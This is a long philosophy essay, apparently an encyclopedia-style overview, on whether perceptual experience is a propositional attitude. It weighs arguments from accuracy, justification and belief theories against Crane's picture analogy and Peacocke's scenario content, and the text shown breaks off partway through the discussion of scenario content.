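# Is perception a propositional attitude? The debate and the challenge from probabilistic perception

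## Propositions, attitudes and perceptual content

A propositional attitude is a mental state that consists in a relation to a proposition, something true or false. Believing that it will rain is one example, as is hoping that it will. Philosophers disagree about whether perception is also a propositional attitude. Many think it is, and that seeing a ripe tomato is fundamentally a belief-like relation to a proposition, such as that the tomato is red. Others think that perception represents the world non-propositionally, or that it relates the perceiver to objects without representing them. More recently, some philosophers have challenged the propositional view because they suspect that perception, like confidence, comes in degrees.

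### A tomato and a bar of soap

*Perception and Probability* (Byrne 2021) uses the example of looking at a tomato to the left of a white bar of soap on a tabletop in good light. You see the tomato. You also see that it is red, and that it is to the left of the soap. In the first report, "see" is followed by a noun for a thing, while in the other two it is followed by a whole sentence, which expresses a proposition.

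A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person can believe. "The tomato is red" and "Il pomodoro è rosso" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and an Italian speaker can believe the same thing about the tomato. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Propositional Attitudes* traces the idea that attitudes relate people to propositions to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Believing that the tomato is ripe and hoping that it is ripe are different attitudes with the same content. The content of a mental state is what the state represents, which need not be located inside anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Contents of Perception* compares it to the contents of a newspaper story, as opposed to the contents of a bucket.

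If the tomato is unripe, your belief that it is ripe is false. Your hope that it is ripe is disappointed rather than false, although what you hoped is false. Philosophers say that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit hopes and desires. Those who liken perception to a propositional attitude mean that it is like belief in this respect.

The grammar of "see that" does not settle whether perception is propositional, as French explains in *Perceptual experience and seeing that p*. Seeing that the tomato is red is a kind of seeing and involves a proposition, but "see that" often has nothing to do with eyes, since a blind person can see that an argument is valid. Even where eyes are involved, French argues, someone who thinks that visual experience is not propositional can still make sense of seeing that something is so. A defender of propositions can likewise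 say that merely seeing the tomato already involves an experience with a proposition as its content.

You can see that the tomato is red only if it is red, but the debate is about experience in general, including illusions and hallucinations. Byrne therefore coins the verb "to ex" for the attitude in question. You ex that the tomato is red in the ordinary scene, and you could ex the same thing when looking at a green tomato under trick lighting. If the soap leads you to conclude that your housemate has been shopping, you have inferred this rather than exed it, and if it is false, your perception was not at fault.

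### Three claims about experience

Discussions of perceptual content often run three claims together:

- Representation: a perceptual experience presents the world as being some way.
- Accuracy: the experience has accuracy conditions, that is, ways the world must be for it to be accurate.
- Relation: having the experience consists in standing in a relation to a proposition.

Representation does not guarantee Accuracy. Someone looking for a bottle of cheap Burgundy is in a state that is about something, but the search is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The fact that experience can mislead is not enough for Accuracy either. A car in the driveway can mislead you into thinking that your neighbour is home, but cars are not accurate or inaccurate. According to the Stanford entry, the better evidence is that people readily judge experiences themselves to be right or wrong. If a red fish looks blue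 to you, most people will say that your experience is wrong about its colour, whatever you go on to believe.

Siegel, in *The Contents of Visual Experience*, has done most to spell out what accuracy is. An experience is accurate when there is no mismatch between it and the situation in which the person has it. Accuracy conditions must also differ from one accurate experience to another. If all accurate experiences met only the condition of being accurate, as all blue things meet the condition of being blue, we could not tell from that condition what any of them represents. An experience can also be partly accurate. For example, if a bar of soap looks white but is really pale green, your experience can be right about where the soap is and wrong about its colour. And an experience can be accurate without being a case of successful seeing. Suppose you hallucinate a tomato and a bar of soap while,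 by a fluke, exactly such a tomato and soap are in front of you. Your experience is veridical, in the sense that it presents things as they are, but you are not seeing the tomato or the soap in front of you.

The contested step is the one from Accuracy to Relation. If an experience has accuracy conditions, it seems that one can always write down a proposition that is true in just those conditions. But a street map may be accurate only if the church is north of the station, and it does not follow that the map is built like a sentence. Siegel distinguishes the two ideas. Her Content View says that visual experiences have contents, which are true or false and which the experience conveys to the person who has it. Her Strong Content View adds that the experience fundamentally consists in taking an attitude to those contents. She defends the Content View and insists that it does not entail the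 strong one. Nor does a relation to a proposition have to have accuracy conditions, at least for attitudes in general, since hoping is such a relation and hopes are not accurate or inaccurate.

### Who accepts which

John Searle accepted all three claims in the 1980s, John McDowell did in the 1990s, and Byrne does now. Kalpokas (2020), in *Perception as a propositional attitude*, says the idea that experience has propositional content is widely held, and disagrees with its best-known critic, Tim Crane. Crane (2009), in *Is perception a propositional attitude?*, accepts Representation and Accuracy but rejects Relation. In his view, experience represents objects, properties and events in a loose "manifold" that lacks the structure of anything one could judge to be true. McDowell later gave up propositional content for a view closer to Crane's. Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and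 Thinking*, also denies that perception is propositional, but he argues from experiments in psychology and neuroscience.

Some philosophers reject all three claims. Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century that experience has a sensory part, a bare feeling that represents nothing about the world, and that judgement is separate. Charles Travis reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite starting point. In his view, seeing presents you with a piece of the environment, which cannot itself be accurate or inaccurate. If you see Sid and Pia touch hands at dinner and conclude that they are having an affair, any mistake lies in how you interpreted what you saw.

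Travis's position is a form of naive realism, the family of views on which the things you see are constituents of your experience. Other naive realist views are harder to classify. French classes them as denying Representation, and many of their defenders describe them that way. Siegel replies that most naive realists think experience presents properties, such as the tomato's redness, as well as objects, and that one can then always ask whether the tomato has the properties it appears to have. If she is right, they have no reason to reject Accuracy and should object only to Relation. To avoid this conclusion, a naive realist would have to say that we see objects but never their properties, which she finds implausible as a description of what seeing is like. Sense-datum theorists, who hold that we directly perceive private mental objects, can accept or reject Accuracy, since perceiving an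 object does not by itself imply anything about accuracy.

Defenders of graded perception do not fit neatly into any of these groups. Suppose you hear a cry and cannot tell whether it comes from a coyote or a baby, and the uncertainty is part of the auditory experience itself. Then there may be no way the world could be that would make your experience simply accurate. One could deny Accuracy for that reason and still accept Representation, and perhaps Relation as well.

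### From cause of belief to bearer of content

The propositional view owes its present standing to a change in the 1980s. In *Perceptual Confidence*, Morrison (2016) recounts that in the 1960s and 1970s many philosophers attributed content to beliefs but not to experiences, which they treated as mere causes of beliefs. He cites David Armstrong and George Pitcher, and Donald Davidson as a later example. In the 1980s Searle, Fred Dretske and Christopher Peacocke, among others, began to attribute content to experiences too, partly because experiences had come to seem similar to beliefs. Experiences can be more or less accurate, they can justify, and one can trust them much as one trusts another person's word.

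The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Perception* gives the earlier period more credit. In 1965 Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that verbs of perception behave like verbs of thought. Vladimir can think about Pegasus though there is no Pegasus, and he can have an experience as of a pink elephant though there is no elephant. The entry reads Armstrong and Pitcher as identifying perceiving with acquiring a belief, not merely treating experience as a cause, so that perceiving had whatever content the belief had. The two accounts differ over how to read Armstrong and Pitcher, but in both the content comes from belief. The Müller-Lyer illusion raised a problem for this view, because its two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows that they are equal. If seeing were acquiring a belief, that person would hold contradictory beliefs, and Armstrong retreated to calling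 perception a "potential belief". Giving experience its own content removes the difficulty, because the lines can then look unequal whatever one believes.

### The propositional view, in two parts

The propositional view says that every perceptual experience has full propositional content, and that to have the experience is to stand in a perceptual relation to that content. Full propositional content is complete, is true or false, and is represented outright. "Red" and "the tomato" are incomplete, since neither is true or false. In the tabletop scene, the content would be something like this: one thing is red and egg-shaped, another is white and box-shaped, and the red one is to the left of the white one. The experience is accurate if and only if this proposition is true.

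As French points out, the view leaves open whether the perceptual relation is itself a kind of belief, and whether a perceiver needs the concept of a cube to experience something as cubic. It also leaves open what propositions are. *The Contents of Perception* sets out the main candidates: a structure containing the tomato itself and the property of being red, the set of possible worlds in which the tomato is red, or, following Frege, a combination of ways in which the tomato and its redness are presented.

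The view has two parts, and an argument against one may not count against the other. The content part is the claim that an experience represents a proposition. The outright part is the claim that the relation to this proposition is all-or-nothing, so that you either ex that the tomato is red or you do not. Crane objects to the content part. The outright part has had much less discussion, and Morrison finds that most if not all writers on perception describe experience without mentioning degrees. Byrne does defend the outright part, remarking that there is "nothing hesitant or tentative" in how the tomato and soap appear.

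The outright part is compatible with several facts that look like counterexamples. An experience that is right about the soap's place and wrong about its colour is partly accurate, but it may represent both outright. Content can also be imprecise. A ball that has rolled away may look to be somewhere between six and ten metres off, and your experience may represent that range outright. Beliefs can be more or less firm, but as Byrne observes, to believe something less firmly is still to believe it. To threaten the outright part, the relation to a proposition must itself have a degree.

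### Credence

The usual model for such a relation is credence, a degree of confidence in a proposition. Writing Cr(p) for a person's credence in the proposition p, an ideally rational person's credences obey three rules:

- Cr(p) is a number from 0 to 1.
- Cr(p) = 1 if p is a logical truth.
- Cr(p or q) = Cr(p) + Cr(q) if p and q cannot both be true.

Suppose the light over the table is poor and you have credence .7 that the round thing is a tomato and .2 that it is an apple. It cannot be both, so your credence that it is one or the other should be .9. Your credence that it is a tomato, an apple or neither should be 1, because that is a logical truth. This leaves .1 for neither.

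Actual people break these rules. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants rated it more likely that a woman named Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. But if Linda is a bank teller, she must be either a feminist bank teller or a non-feminist one. These alternatives exclude each other, so the credences in them should add up to the credence that she is a bank teller, and neither should exceed it.

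Credence differs from outright belief, even outright belief about probabilities. If you know that a coin has a .6 chance of landing heads, you believe outright that the chance is .6. You may also have credence .6 that it will land heads, which is a different state with a different content. Outright belief does not seem to be just high credence either. Suppose that believing something meant having a credence above .8 in it. You could then rationally believe each of two unrelated propositions with credence .85, while your credence in their conjunction was only about .72, too low for belief. Yet it is ordinarily rational to believe the conjunction of two things you rationally believe. Byrne takes such problems to show that belief and credence are distinct, and goes on to argue that there are no credences at all, which is a minority position.

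Credence is normally classed as a propositional attitude. If Oberon has credence .6 that the tomato is ripe and Titania has credence .5, then on the standard account, which Byrne adopts for the sake of argument, they take different attitudes to the same proposition. The degree belongs to the attitude, and the content is as propositional as that of any belief. So if perception came in degrees as credence does, the propositional view's claim that perception is an outright attitude would be false, but perceptual content could still be propositional.

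Sarah Moss would reject this division. She argues that the contents of belief are sets of probability spaces (roughly, assignments of probabilities to possibilities), not propositions. On her account, Oberon's state is a belief whose content is the set of assignments that give a probability of .6 to the tomato being ripe. She has some sympathy for the idea that perception has such contents too. If it does, the claim that perception has propositional content is also in doubt.

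## The case for perception as a propositional attitude

Defenders of the propositional view have mostly argued for its content part and taken the outright part for granted. Some start from familiar features of experience, such as the fact that it can be wrong or that it gives people reasons for their beliefs. Others make the bolder claim that perceiving is a kind of believing, or at least includes believing.

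### From accuracy to content

The simplest argument starts from the fact that experiences can be right or wrong:

1. Every perceptual experience is accurate or inaccurate.
2. If so, every perceptual experience has accuracy conditions.
3. The accuracy conditions of an experience amount to a proposition, which is its content.
4. So every perceptual experience has propositional content.

Siegel defends premise 1 by appealing to how people judge experiences. They call an experience right about one thing and wrong about another, and they would judge a hallucination of an airport less harshly if you happened to be standing in an airport that matched it. She thinks the simplest explanation of these judgments is that experiences themselves vary in accuracy.

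One could try to explain the verdicts without mentioning accuracy, by saying that an experience is veridical if something with certain properties is present and the perceiver could not tell the experience apart from successfully seeing such a thing. Siegel replies that this still compares the properties in the experience with those in the scene, and she sees little difference between such a match and accuracy.

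Premise 2 is safe because accuracy is a property, so there are conditions under which an experience has it. Premise 3 is much weaker. Siegel's own version of the argument stops at the claim that experiences have accuracy conditions, and she warns that these need not be contents. When you see a red cube, the condition that your experience is accurate trivially holds exactly when the experience is accurate, so it counts as an accuracy condition. But your experience conveys something about the cube, not about itself. Contents in Siegel's sense must be conveyed to the perceiver, and the argument includes no reason to think that experiences convey their accuracy conditions.

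Her replacement, the Argument from Appearing, starts from what experiences do convey:

1. Every visual experience presents some cluster of properties, such as being red, cubical and nearby, as belonging to something.
2. If an experience presents a cluster of properties in this way, things are as it presents them only if something has those properties.
3. If so, the experience conveys a condition that the world must meet for the experience to be accurate, namely that something has those properties.
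4. If an experience conveys a condition that is necessary for its accuracy, it also conveys conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.
5. So every visual experience has content.

Premise 2 is close to a truism. In support of premise 3, Siegel describes several ways an experience can convey something. You may naturally come to believe what is conveyed, as you believe that a banana is yellow and bent when you see one. What is conveyed may guide your movements, as when your grip adjusts to the shape of a doorknob although you have no belief about it. Or it may be obvious when you reflect on the experience. If your experience conveys the banana's yellowness in one of these ways, it is hard to see how it could fail to convey that something is yellow.

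Premise 4 deals with details that premise 3 leaves open, such as whether your experience of seeing Franco sitting down would still be accurate if Franco were standing and his twin were sitting in his place. Siegel does not need to decide. People who see Franco sitting naturally believe both that he is sitting and that someone with that appearance is sitting, so either answer yields a condition that the experience conveys.

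The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 1. Travis doubts that the way things look could determine a single way for the world to be. A lemon, a lemon-shaped piece of soap and a small football disguised as a lemon can all share a look, and he asks which of them would have to be there for things to be as they look. Siegel answers that Travis is discussing public looks, which belong to the lemon, whereas content depends on how the lemon looks to a particular perceiver. A lemon can have a lemony look without looking lemony to you. To reject premise 1 itself, Travis would have to say that experience never presents properties. But seeing a teapot is unlike seeing a writhing snake, and Siegel thinks nobody can say how they differ without mentioning the properties the two things appear to have.

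She seems to be right about that, but premise 1 also says that experience presents properties *as belonging to something*, a phrase that is less clear. Siegel explains it by contrasting experience with hope. With your eyes shut, you can hope that there is a red cube in front of you, but the hope does not present this as being the case. The contrast separates experience from hope, but it does not show that experience has the commitment of a belief, because Siegel allows that merely supposing something also presents it as being the case. It also does not show that presentation is always all-or-nothing.

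Even if the Argument from Appearing succeeds, it establishes only the Content View, not the Strong Content View, on which experience is fundamentally an attitude to its contents. On a sense-datum theory like Russell's, seeing a red apple consists in perceiving a private mental object with a property corresponding to redness. Such an experience could count as accurate when an apple with the corresponding properties causes it, and so have content, but it would still fundamentally be a relation to a mental object. Most naive realists can likewise say that the experience has content but is fundamentally a relation to the apple itself. The argument therefore supports the claim that experience has propositional content, but leaves open whether experience is a propositional *attitude*. Crane resists even the claim about content, because accuracy comes in degrees and truth does not.

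### Taking experience at face value

When you believe your eyes, it is natural to say that you believe what they tell you. McDowell made this the centre of his account in *Mind and World* (1994), in a passage that Byrne quotes with approval. "That things are thus and so is the content of the experience", McDowell wrote, and it becomes the content of a judgement if the person decides to take the experience at face value. One can set out the argument like this:

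1. When perception does not mislead you, what you take in is that things are a certain way.
2. You can judge to be so exactly what you take in.
3. What you judge to be so is a proposition.
4. So what you take in is a proposition.

Byrne uses the verb "to ex" for the attitude that this argument requires. He explains it with Reid's metaphor of the testimony of the senses. When you look at the tomato, vision testifies that it is red, much as a friend might tell you. You ex whatever your senses testify to, and if you accept their testimony, you believe it too.

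The metaphor helps to show whether a mistake lies in perception or in inference. Reid considered a man who takes a counterfeit guinea for a real one. According to Reid, the man's senses testified truly about the coin's colour, shape and stamped impression, and the man drew the wrong conclusion. Philosophers who think that vision can represent kinds of object, as well as colours and shapes, may say instead that the man falsely exed that the coin was a guinea. They disagree with Reid about where exing stops and inferring starts, but both accounts rely on the distinction.

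In *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, Byrne points out a limit to the comparison with testimony. When a friend tells you something, you are aware both that she is speaking and of what she says. But in ordinary seeing you need not be aware that you are exing anything, and many animals perceive without ever knowing that they do. So we should not picture a perceiver as reading a message and deciding whether to trust it.

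Byrne describes a way to deny that an illusion justifies belief as well as successful seeing does, even though a person can ex the same proposition in both. There might be a more specific form of exing, which he calls "sensing", that relates people only to truths. Someone who senses that the tomato is red, and takes the experience at face value, knows that it is red. Someone who merely exes this under trick lighting has a belief that is excusable but not justified. Byrne leaves the case of hallucination open, because it is unclear whether there is a suitable proposition for the hallucinator to ex.

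The argument's weak point is the word "exactly" in premise 2, and McDowell himself stopped believing that premise. In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, McDowell (2008) withdrew two assumptions. The first was that if experience draws on a person's conceptual capacities, it must have the sort of content that judgements have. The second was that the content of an experience must include everything the experience enables the person to know without inference. On his later account, experience is still conceptual, but a phrase such as "this red cube", which is neither true nor false, expresses its content better than a sentence does. When you judge that this cube is red, you articulate something that your experience gave you as a whole.

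Some readers had found McDowell's earlier account odd in any case. *McDowell and the Propositionality of Perceptual Content Thesis* notes that, intuitively, someone looking around a room perceives things, such as a desk with its colour, arranged in certain relations. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) argues, by contrast, that McDowell should have kept his earlier account. The face-value argument cannot settle this dispute, because on both of McDowell's accounts people pass from seeing to judging without noticing any inference. The ease of the transition is therefore no evidence that the content stays the same.

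### Reasons for belief

If someone asks why you believe that a cup is white, you may well answer that you see that it is. Kalpokas argues that experience could not play this role unless it had propositional content. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Perceptual experiences give people reasons for their beliefs.
2. An experience can give a reason for a belief only if the content of the experience stands in a suitable logical relation to the content of the belief.
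3. Only contents that are true or false stand in such relations.
4. So perceptual experiences have contents that are true or false, which is to say propositional contents.

In the simplest case, an experience and the belief based on it have the same content. If your experience has the content that the cup is white, and this content is true, then a belief with the same content must also be true, and you need no inference to get from the experience to the belief. In other cases the contents differ, and the content of the experience serves as a premise for the belief. Kalpokas argues that content that is neither true nor false cannot support a belief in either way, because it has no truth to pass on.

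Kalpokas uses this to criticise the main alternatives. On McDowell's later account, a judgement unpacks the content "this red cube". That may explain where the judgement comes from, but a reason is a consideration in favour of something, and "this red cube" does not count in favour of anything being true. Richard Kimberly Heck has proposed that judgements "track" or "conceptualise" the content of experience, but Kalpokas objects that neither word describes giving a reason. Peacocke held that experience has "scenario content", which specifies how surfaces and features fill the space around the perceiver, but he added a second level of content, on which one perceives something *as square*, before claiming that experience provides good reasons for belief. Kalpokas thinks this second level has much the same structure as "that thing is square", and he suspects that it is simply propositional content.

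Premise 2 needs more defence than these criticisms provide. In the simplest case, the proposition that the cup is white is supposed to help justify the belief that the cup is white, yet nobody would accept "because it is white" as evidence that it is white. Your *seeing* it seems to matter. A hope that the cup is white has the same content as the belief but gives you no reason to hold it. Kalpokas can reply that he claims only that propositional content is necessary for giving reasons, not that it is sufficient. But if something besides content helps to give the reason, an opponent can ask why it could not be sufficient without that content, and why a perceptual state of the right kind could not support a belief without standing in any logical relation to it.

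Premise 1 is also disputed. Tyler Burge has given up the idea that experiences are reasons, as Kalpokas acknowledges. *Perceptual experience and perceptual knowledge* presents grounds for doubting that experience provides reasons, while defending the commonsense idea that it is a distinctive source of knowledge. Byrne, who accepts that perception has propositional content, raises a similar doubt about evidence. On one traditional view, if you know by vision that a dark spot is moving, your evidence is "appearances". Byrne thinks this probably requires too much sophistication, and if knowledge of the spot requires evidence, it seems that knowledge of the appearances should too. He finds it plausible that some perceptual knowledge rests on no further evidence. If so, the argument from justification would lose much of its force, although its conclusion might still be true.

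Even if the argument were sound, it would not show whether perception involves degrees of confidence, since credences also ordinarily count as having propositional content. Kalpokas himself allows that in more complex cases an experience may only make a belief more probable.

### Perceiving as believing

Belief theories of perception promise more. If one of them is true, there is a short argument for both parts of the propositional view:

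1. To have a perceptual experience is, or includes, believing something.
2. To believe something is to stand in an all-or-nothing relation to a proposition.
3. So to have a perceptual experience is, or includes, standing in an all-or-nothing relation to a proposition.

Some theories identify experience with a belief or its acquisition, while others say only that experience includes a belief. Armstrong holds that perceiving is acquiring a belief, which makes experience an event rather than a state. Kathrin Glüer holds that experiences are beliefs with unusual contents. On her view, when you see a red apple, you believe that it *looks* red. Quilty-Dunn's *Believing in Perceiving* defends a theory, which he traces to Reid, that an experience has two components, a sensory state and a belief caused by that state. The sensory state need not be propositional, so this theory supports only the claim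 that part of every experience is a propositional attitude.

Byrne holds that exing something entails believing it, but he does not think that one can analyse exing as belief plus other ingredients. He compares exing to knowledge. Many philosophers think that knowing something entails believing it, and some of them doubt that anyone can break knowledge down into belief and further conditions.

Byrne's main argument for this begins with animals. Bees can learn to fly through mazes and to tell two objects from three. It is natural to say that they know things about their surroundings, and if knowledge requires belief, they also have beliefs. Humans sometimes refuse to believe what they see, but simpler animals never do. These animals did not need to evolve a separate step of accepting what they perceive, because acceptance could be part of perception from the start. Evolution works by small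 changes, so human perception probably still works in basically the same way. Byrne admits that this argument is "hardly decisive", but adds that his view helps to explain why we have perceptual experiences at all. Block once imagined a "superblindsighter", whose visual processing produces beliefs about objects without any visual experience of them. If experience and belief are separate states, it is not obvious how the experience that the superblindsighter lacks would help anyone to know things.

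Quilty-Dunn's case rests on the claim that perceptual beliefs form automatically. When you see a tiger, you believe there is one without inferring it, and you cannot decide not to. An animal that first checked whether a tiger was plausible in the circumstances would be slower to run away. The check would also be hard, because the animal would have to work out which of its many other beliefs were relevant. Automatic belief in general has some experimental support. In 1993 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people statements identified as false, and found that those who were distracted drew inferences from them anyway. But that experiment concerned language, and Quilty-Dunn notes that apparently nobody has tested the same thing in perception.

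Belief theories are hard to combine with the argument from justification. If seeing that the cup is white already includes believing that it is white, the experience can hardly be your reason for coming to believe it. Kalpokas keeps the two claims apart and says his thesis concerns only the kind of content experience has. Glüer can accept both, because she distinguishes the belief that the cup looks white from the belief that it is white, and the first can be a reason for the second.

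### Known illusions

Most philosophers reject belief theories because of the problem that troubled Armstrong: illusions such as the Müller-Lyer persist after one has found them out. The cover of Block's book shows another example, Akiyoshi Kitaoka's "rotating snakes", a set of printed circles that appear to move. As Firestone and Phillips (2023), in *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, say of it, what you think about the circles differs from how you see them. The objection is short:

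1. The Müller-Lyer lines look unequal to a person who knows that they are equal.
2. That person does not believe that they are unequal.
3. So a person can have a perceptual experience without believing what it represents.

Byrne and Quilty-Dunn both reject premise 2. The person certainly believes that the lines are equal, but Byrne says she may also believe that they are unequal, because people sometimes have contradictory beliefs. He suggests that humans have learned to inhibit the beliefs that come with perception. Like a delusion, an inhibited belief would be cut off from much of the person's reasoning and would survive evidence against it.

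One might object that a state so unresponsive to evidence is not a belief. Tamar Gendler argues this way about a man who trembles in a cage hanging high above the ground, despite convincing evidence that he is safe. She concludes that he does not believe he is in danger, since beliefs change in response to evidence. Byrne replies that beliefs *should* change in response to evidence, but that some plainly do not. He also thinks that a belief can be defective while the believer has an excellent excuse, so the person looking at the lines need not be open to blame for her false belief.

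Quilty-Dunn tries to explain why such a belief would have so little influence. His example is the Ames room, a room built so that one person can look nearly twice as tall as another who is merely farther away. Once you know the trick, he says, you still believe that the nearer person is taller, but you no longer endorse this belief. To endorse a belief is to attribute it to yourself and be willing to assert and defend it. He compares this to the case of someone who edges away from a stranger on the subway, briefly notices the racist belief behind the movement, and disowns the belief but still has it.

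Quilty-Dunn thinks we should expect the unendorsed belief not to act much like a belief, because other mental states can block its dispositions. You may want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge, yet stay in your chair because you have a paper to finish. You still believe the beer is there. Similarly, your belief about the person's height would guide what you say and do if you did not know about the room. Some of its effects might survive even though you do know, just as a tiger in virtual reality can frighten someone who knows it is not there.

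The fear is weak evidence, since a tiger might frighten you merely by appearing to be there. Many philosophers now say that experience involves "seemings", propositional attitudes that fall short of belief, and seemings can explain the fear equally well. Quilty-Dunn replies that the two theories make different predictions. If you believe that something is an apple and you want to eat one, the belief and the desire can lead you straight to reach for it, whereas a seeming would first have to produce a belief. He also proposes an experiment with the Kanizsa figure, in which people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. If they have to overcome a belief that there is a triangle, they should be slower to deny that there is one than people who are not under the illusion. Until someone finds such effects, the contradictory beliefs that his theory needs remain possible, but the evidence does not require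 them. His distinction between perceptual beliefs and the "central" beliefs that come from conscious inference is also open to question. In *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, Helton and Nanay (2023) consider three ways of distinguishing perceptual beliefs from other beliefs and argue that there is no unproblematic way to do it.

Glüer's theory avoids contradictory beliefs, because believing that the lines look unequal is consistent with believing that they are equal. But the lines do look unequal, so on this theory the experience of someone under the illusion has a true content. This is awkward for anyone persuaded by the argument from accuracy, which starts from the judgement that such experiences are wrong.

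Another view is that experiences are beliefs only some of the time. On Jack Lyons's theory, the conceptual part of an experience is a belief when it functions as one and a mere "percept" when it does not, as in a known illusion. Quilty-Dunn objects that Lyons confuses what a state is doing with what it is disposed to do. In *Overlap*, Montessori goes further and argues that an entire experience can be a belief. If you see a dog in a tree and accept what you see, your experience becomes a belief rather than producing a separate one. If you think you are hallucinating, it does not become a belief.

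This handles known illusions easily, but it gives up premise 1 of the belief argument, which was about all experiences. The propositional view still has some support. Montessori assumes that beliefs have propositional content, and says that an experience keeps its content when it becomes a belief. If both are right, any experience that can become a belief must already have propositional content, whether or not the perceiver ever accepts it. But this again assumes that the content of an experience can be exactly what one goes on to believe, which McDowell came to doubt.

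## Perception without propositions: pictures, icons and direct contact with objects

Crane thinks the content of an experience is never something one could go on to believe. In *Is perception a propositional attitude?* he likens experiences to pictures, which can be accurate without being true. Other critics of the propositional view propose more detailed accounts of perceptual content, and some deny that perception has content at all.

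### A portrait of Anna

Suppose that Anna has grey eyes, a narrow face and a scar on her chin. A painter gets her eyes and the scar right but makes her face a little too broad. The portrait is fairly accurate. A second portrait, with the same broad face and no scar, is less accurate. It would be odd to call either of them true or false. Crane's first argument, which he directs against the argument from accuracy, starts from cases like this:

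1. Pictures and experiences can be more or less accurate.
2. Propositions cannot be more or less true.
3. So being accurate is not the same as being true.
4. So the fact that experiences are accurate or inaccurate does not show that they have propositional content.

The degrees in premise 1 are degrees of fit between a picture and its subject, not degrees of confidence. The painter may have given Anna's face a perfectly crisp outline that is too broad. So even if Crane is right, experience could still represent things outright, without assigning them degrees of confidence.

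Kalpokas accepts that accuracy differs from truth but thinks this is compatible with the propositional view, because descriptions can also be more or less accurate. If you say that Anna has grey eyes, a broad face and a scar on her chin, and two of these claims are true, your description is more accurate than one that gets only her eyes right. Each proposition in it is still either true or false. Kalpokas suggests that the content of a picture is likewise a set of propositions, and that the picture is more accurate the more of them are true. He says the same about experiences. When someone looks at the Müller-Lyer lines, their experience correctly represents that there are two lines but misrepresents their lengths.

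This deals better with Anna's missing scar than with her broad face. A slightly broad face is closer to the truth than a very broad one, although both are wrong about the same feature. Kalpokas considers a similar case in which a light brown table looks dark brown at one moment and black at another. His first answer is that both experiences mislead you equally if you want to know whether the table is light brown. That may be so, but if you wanted to find a chair that roughly matched the table, the first experience would serve you better. His second answer is more convincing. "The table is dark brown" is also less inaccurate than "The table is black", but nobody concludes that these sentences are neither true nor false.

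Counting true propositions is still a poor measure of accuracy, since a portrait could show every button on Anna's coat correctly but get her face wrong. But the propositional view requires only that there be one or more propositions whose truth would make the portrait perfectly accurate, not that accuracy be measured by counting them. Crane's argument does not rule out such propositions.

It makes some difference whether a portrait's content is one proposition or several. If it were a single long conjunction, one wrong button would make the whole portrait false, which seems harsh. Grzankowski (2015), in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, mentions an alternative from Josh Dever's work on language. Someone who says "Barack Obama, formerly governor of Illinois, is the 44th president of the United States" gets something right and something wrong, since Obama was never a governor. Dever holds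 that the sentence expresses two propositions that are not joined into one, so there is no single proposition to call true or false. If pictures and experiences are like this, that would help explain why people hesitate to call a portrait false. The propositional view would then need a small amendment to say that an experience is a relation to several propositions at once.

### Describing a content

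A defender of the propositional view might reply that one can always write a sentence describing how a portrait represents Anna. Crane answers that "describing the content and being the content are not the same thing", and gives the example of Napoleon's love for Josephine. In his view, the sentence "There is someone who is identical with Josephine" describes the content of that love, but Napoleon loved Josephine, not a proposition about her.

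Kalpokas responds that if perceptual content were non-propositional, sentences could not describe it properly. A sentence applies a predicate to a subject, and non-propositional content contains no predicates, so any sentence would give it a structure it lacks. We would also be unable to say "Things are not as they visually appear", because there would be no proposition to negate. But a sentence need not resemble what it describes. "A waltz has three beats in a bar" describes waltzes well, though waltzes contain no predicates. Kalpokas seems to confuse describing a content with expressing it.

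He also has a safer response. If sentences can describe content of any kind, the fact that they can describe perceptual content is no evidence either way about whether it is propositional. Crane needs more than this, because as Kalpokas reads him, he concludes that experience has non-propositional content merely because the arguments for propositional content fail, and those arguments could fail even if their conclusion were true.

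In *The Given*, Crane (2010) offers a positive account of how propositions relate to experience. Suppose you see a red surface. Following Michael Tye, one can say that your experience is accurate only if that very surface is red. One can also say that it is accurate as long as there is some red surface in front of you, since a duplicate would have looked the same. David Chalmers thinks we need not choose, because one experience can have several contents. Crane finds this plausible, but he points out that you take in a single scene when you look at the surface, rather than receiving several messages. He concludes that philosophers use the propositions to model your experience, and that they are not what it consciously conveys to you.

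He borrows a comparison from David Lewis. We can give the weight of a bag of sugar in kilos by relating it to the number 1, but having a weight is not fundamentally a matter of being related to a number. Similarly, we can correctly relate your experience to a proposition, but the experience itself is a particular event that represents the world from your point of view at one moment. Nobody else can have it, and it ends when you look away. Your judgement that the surface is red, by contrast, has a content that other people can share and that you can still accept tomorrow.

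An obvious objection is that Crane has confused the content of an experience with its vehicle, the thing that does the representing. A newspaper story is printed in ink, but the ink is not part of what the story is about. Crane answers that he uses "content" for whatever the experience conveys to the person who has it. If an experience represents the world somewhat as an image does, this affects what the experience is like, and so is part of its content in his sense. The dispute is then partly verbal, since his opponents use "content" for how the world must be for the experience to be accurate.

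Crane also applies the comparison with weight to beliefs, and holds that no belief is fundamentally a relation to a proposition, so the comparison doesn't distinguish perception from belief either. If he is right, perception could still be as much a propositional attitude as belief is, which is all that many defenders of the propositional view claim.

### Filling the space around you

Peacocke's theory of scenario content explains in much more detail what non-propositional content might be. To specify a scenario, one picks a point on the perceiver's body, such as the centre of the chest, and three axes through it, running front to back, left to right, and up and down. One then says, for every point around the body, whether there is a surface there and, if so, its colour, texture and orientation. The result is one complete way of filling the space around the perceiver. Nobody's eyesight is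 perfectly sharp, so many slightly different ways will fit the same experience, and the scenario includes all of them. The experience is correct if one of them matches the perceiver's actual surroundings.

When you look at a crumpled napkin, you have no words for its exact shape, and even a long list of sentences would leave much of it out. A scenario specifies every fold you can see, but Peacocke says a description of it in ordinary language can be "at most partial".

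The scenario does not capture every aspect of experience. A square tile standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, although its surface fills the same space either way. This is one reason Peacocke adds a second level of content, on which you perceive the tile *as* square or *as* diamond-shaped.

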